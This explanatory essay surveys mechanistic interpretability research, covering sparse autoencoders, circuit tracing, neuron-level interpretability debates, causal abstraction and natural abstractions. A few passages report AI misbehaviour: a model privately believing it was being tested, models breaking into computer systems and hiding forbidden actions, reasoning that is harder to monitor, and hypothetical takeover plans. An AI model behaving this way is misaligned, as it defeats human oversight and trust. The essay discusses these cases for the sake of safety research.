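Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In an automated test, another language model explained each dictionary entry and then used its explanation to predict where the entry would be active. The scores were similar to those for trained models. Even random weights give each word its own pattern of activations, and any given word is rare, so a dictionary can find an entry for it by picking up structure that comes from the text. Trained models may well contain further features that random ones lack, but a good score on this test is not evidence of them without a comparison to an untrained network's score.

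Patrick Leask and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, asked whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same units. They moved entries from large dictionaries into small ones. Some entries added information that the small dictionary lacked, which showed that it was incomplete. Others only replaced existing entries with more specific versions. They then trained a small autoencoder on the entries of a larger one and found that these entries could be broken down further. An entry for Einstein, for instance, split into something like "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

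The training objective makes this likely. Suppose those three properties are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a sentence about Einstein activates all three at strength 1. Three separate entries have a total strength of 3. One entry that points along their sum can produce the same vector at a strength of √3, or about 1.73. So an autoencoder with spare entries lowers its penalty by adding one for Einstein, whether or not the model itself represents Einstein as a unit. Bricken and colleagues had seen something related in 2023, when a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary.

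A larger sparse autoencoder finds different features in the same network, whereas chemists with more powerful instruments still find the same elements. This does not make the features useless, because a map of provinces and a map of villages can both be accurate. But it is evidence against the idea that a sparse autoencoder finds the network's own smallest parts.

### A quarter of the prompts

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, the most ambitious attempt so far to explain a network's behavior in terms of its parts. For a given prompt, the researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dictionary features, added correction terms for what the features missed, and drew a graph of which features influenced which.

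In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the answer as near 92, another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, so its answer did not reveal the two groups of features.

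The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that the published cases were successes and that even these showed only part of the mechanism. For example, the graphs did not explain how the model selected the earlier words it drew on. Understanding how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The researchers picked the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the quarter does not measure how much of the model they understood. It is also hard to guarantee from these results how a model will behave on prompts that nobody has traced.

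### Tools that need not explain everything

Sparse autoencoders had already disappointed Nanda's team at Google DeepMind on practical tasks. The team found, for example, that harmful requests were better detected by a linear probe, which is a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples without a dictionary. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It would judge its progress by proxy tasks, which Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* are tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

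A typical proxy task is to train a model to have a hidden fault and then test whether an investigator using some method can find it. Heap and colleagues showed that a method can produce plausible labels even for a random network. This task avoids that problem because whoever planted the fault knows the right answer and can check the investigator's findings against it, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip. However, success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, which could have a different structure.

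*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a tool that did well on a task of this kind. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into text, and the other learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards them for reconstructing the original activations. The tool is still an autoencoder, but its bottleneck is ordinary language instead of a dictionary of directions.

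The training rewards text only for letting the other copy recover the numbers, not for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the passages nevertheless read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these cases with other methods, which seems essential because a fluent passage, unlike a list of numbers, can contain false statements.

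### Back to single neurons

Meanwhile some researchers had started to question the move away from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. Researchers who trace what produced an answer can therefore use neurons without needing a longer list of parts, and they can skip training a second network that copies the first one imperfectly. However, ten neurons might account for an answer without anyone being able to say what any of them does.

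The arithmetic also gives a reason to expect neurons to be special. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1. The rule that turns negative totals into zero gives 1 and 0. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same two totals become 1.41 and 0. The rule would leave these unchanged, so in the original terms the result would be 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, this encourages features to line up with neurons, while an opposing force, superposition, pushes them out of line.

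In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire. He had seen the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times, but when he spent a few seconds looking for what they had in common, he noticed that they all contained a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share.

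The pool table is the important item on that list because someone who thought the neuron meant "V shape" would have predicted it, but someone who thought it meant "cat or car" would not. By Ladyman and Ross's standard, "V shape" is therefore the better pattern, though it is less obvious how that description covers the cat legs in the 2020 account.

Other evidence in the essay bears more directly on superposition. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, on the same data and at the same size. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained version. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small version had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for different sorts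 of car. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been the most jumbled. The essay also reports that no later neuron reads out the combination of dog neurons that seemed to contain a car feature, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it.

He attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect further patterns during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

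All this is a serious problem for superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, but it does not show that superposition never happens. Elhage and colleagues' small networks use it, at least when their inputs are rare and independent. A language model deals with many more such things than a network that sorts photographs.

### Why 1.7% and 90% do not compare

For language models, Cammarata relied on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counted each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

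Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata and others at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on passages that activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 scored above 0.7, meaning the explanation accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

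That test is much harder to pass than a test for one main job. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to various stories about voyages and steam engines, and the *Titanic* accounts for 40% of the variation in its responses. An explanation that mentioned only the ship could score at most √0.4, or 0.63, and would fail. Under the 2026 audit's categories, the same neuron would have one main job with related offshoots.

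| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Question | Can GPT-4 predict the activity from a short explanation? | Does it have one main meaning? | Does it have one main job? |
| Yes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, reported by Hindustan Times, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and an easier question, in unknown proportions. Counting poles also raises the last figure, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative counts as two clean poles.

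Better tools do account for some of it. In a tool that showed only the preceding text, the *Titanic* neuron appeared to have "unrelated jobs", when it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. Cammarata himself warned against relying on any single score, and said the exact number depends on what counts as one thing.

### The critics

Nanda criticized the essay on roughly this point. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

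He also worried that the explanation would be incomplete even if every label were right. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 1.3 trillion pairs of them, in addition to larger groups. Knowing what each neuron usually responds to does not tell us what all the combinations do. Cammarata, by contrast, expects each explanation to constrain the ones around it, so that the work gets easier as it progresses, like a crossword. So far he has shown this for an image network that he feels he mostly understands, and it remains a hope for the largest language models.

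*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher judgments. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible. Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 weights for every neuron, and we learn from a label such as "V shapes" when a neuron fires, but almost nothing about how those weights make it fire or what later neurons do with the result. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one word to another and contain no neurons of this kind. Still, neither figure rests on an agreed measure of understanding, and it would be easy to get almost any percentage by choosing a different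 measure.

"Hunch" seems too harsh a word for the work on InceptionV1, where Cammarata trained new networks as a test that could have failed. It fits the language-model figures better. He calls that audit preliminary, and the technical companion paper had not yet appeared when the essay came out. Outsiders cannot check the 90% figure until they know how the neurons were sampled and who decided that two responses were related.

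### Anthropic changes course

On 3 December 2026, seven weeks after the essay, the team behind much of this research announced that it had moved in the other direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the Anthropic team had mostly aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

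One of his reasons was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. People who rely on reading what a model writes will therefore miss more. Another reason was that models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such a case have to find out what the model was responding to when it acted, and they cannot wait for a complete theory.

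The team had also learned from its own results that fully explaining a model's mechanisms was difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now builds on tools of this sort to monitor models in use, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Like Levins's fishery biologists, the team gave up one virtue to get another. It did so because of what people can manage in the time available, not because anyone had shown that a complete account is impossible. The team also moved from reduction to abstraction. A passage of text about what a model is "thinking" describes the whole state coarsely, without identifying which parts produced it. Woodward's question about whether the omitted details matter applies fully to such a description.

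### Missing concepts

Cammarata's most general claim was that polysemanticity "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". To call a neuron polysemantic is to say that nobody has a good explanation of it yet. The reason may be poor tools or poor explanations, but it may also be a fact about the network, which may have learned badly or really have packed unrelated things together.

A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* shows how researchers who lack a concept could misread a network. In its example, a network that predicts how gases behave contains a quantity that tracks entropy, which measures how many arrangements of the molecules fit what can be seen from outside. The quantity rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. If equal amounts of helium and neon sit on either side of a partition at 300 K, removing the partition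 raises their entropy as much as heating them to 476 K with the partition in place. Someone who knows thermodynamics would recognize both changes as increases in entropy, but researchers who have only the concepts "warm" and "mixed" would conclude that the quantity is polysemantic.

In 2020, researchers studying InceptionV1 described neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Nobody had expected these neurons, and they puzzled the researchers until they saw that the neurons help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language could have trouble with features like this, since there was no word for them.

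The opposite danger is that a determined observer can find a common thread in almost anything. The step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop, but someone who sees only the finished neuron won't find what the two pieces of text share. It is reasonable for Nanda to call that neuron polysemantic and for Cammarata to call it one neuron with a history.

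They could still agree about what the network does with it. If two things really are packed into one neuron, later neurons have to separate them, using other neurons to cancel whichever meaning is absent, much as the pentagon network has to subtract 0.309. If the neuron stands for one thing, later neurons can use its output in the same way whatever activated it. For example, a V is some evidence for a cat and some evidence for a car, so nothing needs cancelling. Cammarata's best argument about the car and the dogs also concerned what the network does, because it depended on whether any later neuron uses the combination, whatever words people choose to describe it. To find out which case applies to a given neuron, researchers have to change its activation and see how that affects later neurons.

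## Testing a simple account of a network by intervention, from 2021

Researchers can find out whether an activation matters by changing it and watching the output. To test an account of what the network is doing, they also need to use the account to predict the result of each change. Since 2021 they have had a formal way to do this, called causal abstraction. It grew out of the more general question of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

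### Two routes to the same result

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses the example of 99 people voting on a proposal. A campaign can run either of two advertisements, both or neither. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The simple model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, where members of the same group respond to advertising in the same way. It keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and which side wins.

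The definition needs a map, written τ, that turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. Here τ adds up the votes in each group. It also needs a rule, ω, that matches interventions on the detailed model with interventions on the simple one. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(detailed model after i) = simple model after ω(i).

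Intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. If someone runs the first advertisement in the detailed model and counts the votes, the totals must match those in the simple model after the same advertisement. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because the same total can have different effects.

Whether one model counts as an abstraction of another depends on which interventions are permitted. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose them. Beckers and Halpern showed that if the modeller permits none and considers only one starting situation, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other. They therefore used τ to determine which interventions are permitted. Fixing all 33 votes in a group is part of the test because it corresponds to fixing the group's total in the simple model. Fixing one person's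 vote is excluded because it has no counterpart there. They expected the most useful version to be constructive abstraction, in which each variable in the simple model has its own separate set of detailed variables.

### Swapping a sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to trained networks. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Under the proposed account, the network first computes S = a + b, stores the result somewhere, and then adds c.

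1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the place where S is supposed to be.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but put the recorded activations in that place.
4. If the account is right, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12.

This is an interchange intervention. A single one is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs doesn't rule out that the place holds b + c instead. If it does, the network will add 5 + 6 to the original a, which is 1, and the output will again be 12. Taking the replacement from (4, 5, 9) would distinguish the two accounts, because the original account predicts 12 and the b + c account predicts 15.

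Researchers therefore make many swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the account give the same output. If each number is a single digit, there are a million possible pairs of inputs, and it is easy to work out how the account S = a + b would score on all of them. Here a′, b′ and c′ are the numbers in the input that supplies the replacement.

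| What the place really holds | Output after the swap | Accuracy of the account |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | a′ + b′ + c | 100% |
| b + c | a + b′ + c′ | 6.7% |
| The whole sum | a′ + b′ + c′ | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | a + b + c | 6.7% |

The last row shows the advantage of intervention over a probe. A probe might read a + b perfectly from a place that has no effect on the output, like Jonas and Kording's "brightness" transistors.

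Geiger and colleagues also tested two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained tricky combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on Google's language model BERT, got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed an account that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other, a simpler network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

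### When no neuron holds the sum

An account can be correct even if no single neuron holds S. Suppose two neurons have activations p = 0.6S + 0.8c and q = 0.8S − 0.6c, and the network outputs 1.4p + 0.2q, which equals S + c. For (1, 2, 3) the activations are 4.2 and 0.6, and for (4, 5, 6) they are 10.2 and 3.6. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with its value from (4, 5, 6), the account predicts an output of 12. Replacing only p gives 14.4 and replacing only q gives 6.6, so testing one neuron at a time can make the account seem wrong. The combination 0.6p + 0.8q equals S, and changing it from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3 makes p 7.8, q 5.4 and the output 12.

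*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that looks for such combinations. It trains a rotation of the activations until swaps produce the outputs that the account predicts. The method can find features that are directions instead of neurons, but the search is now trained toward the desired answers.

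### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map's complexity, any network that solves a task fits any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. They considered these assumptions reasonable for real networks.

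Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from its pattern. For the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the table needs only an entry that sends this combination to some pattern that makes the network output 12, even if the network never computed 4 + 5.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In one task, the text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and Kristi then gives something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two names is repeated and then outputs the other. With a second neural network as the map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the random models, so the map must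 have done most of the computation.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about physical objects in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves through a fixed set of states according to rules). A traffic light, for example, goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states over four minutes can be labelled p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. If "red" means p₁ or p₄, "green" means p₂ and "amber" means p₃, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the traffic light. Lerchner's argument that the same voltages can play different tunes is similar.

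David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system implements a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in situations that did not arise. For example, a traffic light with a pedestrian button would have turned red if someone had pressed it. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that this condition was still too easy to meet for some simple automata, so he also required that if a program's state has several components, each must correspond to a separate part of the object.

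Constructive abstraction meets both of Chalmers's conditions, because swaps test what would have happened in other circumstances and each variable has its own neurons. Distributed alignment search relaxes the condition about separate parts, because its map can mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing them up. This does limited harm if the map is a rotation, but an arbitrary map brings back the problem of the rock. Researchers cannot solve this by requiring separate neurons again, because they would then have to reject the correct account of the network with activations p and q.

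### Forty-five thousand accounts of XOR

Even with strict maps, many accounts can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "either but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

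They first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves. For each part, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logical operations that was consistent with the activations. There were about 536 labellings per part, or 45,543 in all. They then started instead from two algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

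Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to about four tasks.

XOR is an unusually easy case for a labelling to fit, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which may rule out most false accounts. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

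They also ask whether it matters which account one accepts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may also be content with any account that works. But two accounts that give the same predictions for every input can still give different predictions about what will happen if someone deletes a neuron or trains the network further, and a safety researcher might well need to know that.

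### What could narrow the choice

One option is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues tracked a language model with 410 million weights during training, and it began to learn the task with the two names after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match from the start, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but the researchers admitted that they could not formally justify preferring it. There is also good evidence that networks store some features in ways that linear maps miss.

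Preferring the simplest algorithm does not help much either. Méloux and colleagues point out that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it needed one more component.

Testing on new inputs seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it failed, as a lookup table would if it had no entries for the new names. Ladyman and Ross also required a real pattern to hold in new cases, and the test does not depend on any theory of how networks store information. But the new inputs have to be different enough from the training inputs, since the same kind of map did work on new sentences that used familiar names. The test also cannot be used on XOR, which has no new inputs to try.

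Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this principle, they alter parts of a network that do not affect the task, which produces variants with the same interpretation. If the original network's activations resemble another network's at least as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, the two networks probably work in the same way.

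They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another but only 0.01 against the counting procedures. On the task with two names, language models from two families scored 0.73 and 0.92 within each family and 0.13 between the families, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

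If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one that works in the same way. But the method still relies on an assumption about linearity, because it measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. It also requires researchers to know which parts do not affect the task.

### The clock

These problems appear in a network that researchers understand unusually well, one that does modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

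Small networks often memorize the sums they are trained on and only much later, apparently suddenly, start getting new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one kind of network had learned and found that the change was gradual (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The general method, now known as the clock, grew stronger while the network still relied on memorized answers, which faded afterwards. With a modulus of 5, the clock adds 3 and 4 as follows.

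1. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and represent each by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, or (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288 degrees, or (0.309, −0.951).
2. Add the angles A and B using the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives (−0.809, 0.588), which is at 144 degrees.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its place on the circle and this point. The scores for 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

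The number 2 gets the highest score, which is correct because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Real networks use several circles with different spacings and add up the scores.

### The pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply one input by the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a network that lacked the usual means of multiplying inputs because they had fixed its attention, the part of a transformer that normally adjusts how much each input contributes. The network still learned to add with a modulus of 59 and still placed the numbers on circles, but it then averaged the two inputs' points.

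In the example above, the average of the points for 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at 252 degrees. The averages for 0 and 2 and for 1 and 1 are both at 72 degrees, directly opposite. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 therefore lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the average is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

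The pizza method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because the average of their points is then close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. Its scores are the clock method's scores multiplied by |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two numbers. A second circle, with a spacing of 144 degrees, helps because numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on the other.

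| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score, 72-degree circle | Pizza's score, 144-degree circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, but in a standard transformer it mostly did not. When they isolated one circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with a single circle and 91% with three. A researcher who looked only for circles would have found them in both networks and might have concluded that both used the clock method.

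### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about splitting a calculation into smaller ones. For example, when we add 60 and 41 with a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, the answer must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen of the numbers from 0 to 90 meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both.

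A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way. The networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on its circle. The groups from different circles overlap, and the correct answer is the one that fits best in all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that with a modulus of 59, five randomly chosen circles have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. With a modulus of 5,900, nine circles are enough for the same guarantee. When they trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks on many moduli, the number of circles grew roughly logarithmically.

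*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar proposal in geometric terms. A pair of positions on a circle corresponds to one point on the surface of a doughnut, and modular addition maps that point to a position on a single circle. Under this hypothesis, clocks and pizzas approximate the same operation through different intermediate steps.

Whether there are one or two algorithms then depends on what we want to explain. The abstract account explains why a few circles are enough for every network at once, which is a benefit of multiple realizability. But it leaves out how a network combines the two numbers, which helps determine the network's mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza network failed completely on pairs a certain distance apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. By Woodward's test, the omitted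 detail is relevant to explaining these mistakes but not to explaining why a few circles are enough.

Networks that do modular multiplication looked much messier than those that do addition until researchers found a better way to describe them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the apparent mess came from analysing the networks with a tool suited to addition. The difficulty was partly in the observers' concepts, as it was with the neuron that tracks entropy. If we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3⁴, 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³. To multiply 4 by 5, we can add the exponents, which gives 9. Powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so an exponent of 9 is equivalent to 3, and the answer is 3³, or 6. The networks were doing this, so they are clocks too, with the numbers in a different order.

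### What philosophers and neuroscientists ask for

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also want more attention to behaviour, especially to where a model breaks down, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. The pizza network, for example, has trouble with distant pairs.

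This pluralism fits clocks and pizzas well, because the abstract account and the detailed ones answer different questions. It fits the XOR network less well, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed and still found thousands of accounts that could not all be true.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use an example from neuroscience to show that an intervention can fail to reveal what a part does. A zebra finch stops singing at once when experimenters briefly silence one region of its brain, but it recovers its song after they destroy the region permanently. The immediate effect came partly from disrupting other circuits, so it did not show what the region does. Language models can also compensate when researchers remove a component. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing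 that a part matters and showing what role it plays. To show its role, they argue, researchers should state what operation they think it performs, then predict which later quantities will change and which will stay the same.

They also recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold when the network changes. Most of the modular addition networks that Zhong and colleagues examined placed the numbers on circles, but changing a network's attention strength or width could switch its method of combining the numbers from the "clock" to the "pizza".

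## Whether different learners form the same abstractions, from 2021

Nobody told the modular addition networks to place numbers on circles, yet most of them did. If different learners usually arrive at the same abstractions, researchers can expect to find familiar concepts even in a network they have never studied. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided this idea into three claims:

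- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox we need only the gear's angle. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, it soon becomes almost impossible to tell where they started, because tiny differences grow with each collision. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a learner predicting the balls' state much later can use little else.

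Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. The world might allow many good summaries, and different learners might settle on different ones. A reader's comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes "useful" abstractions from "unique" ones, and cites competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. Learners might also share a summary that people lack, such as the detectors in InceptionV1 for fine texture beside coarse texture. Wentworth cared about the third claim because people value things like trees and other people, not arrangements of atoms. Specifying an AI system's goals would be much easier if the system had the same concepts.

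### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition under which one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or latent. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
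- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas that has settled comes close to meeting both conditions. Thermometers in two distant regions give the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell us almost nothing more about those in the other.

One condition can hold without another. For example, suppose a coin's bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂.

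The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because if we know that it is 0.9, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. But the bias is only approximately redundant, because we can estimate it from 1,000 flips only to within about three percentage points.

The majority result, heads or tails, has the opposite strengths. The two batches have the same majority about 98% of the time, so either batch is usually enough to identify it. But the majority does not mediate between the batches. If we know only that most flips came up heads, we expect about 750 heads in the second batch, but seeing 900 heads in the first would raise our estimate to about 900.

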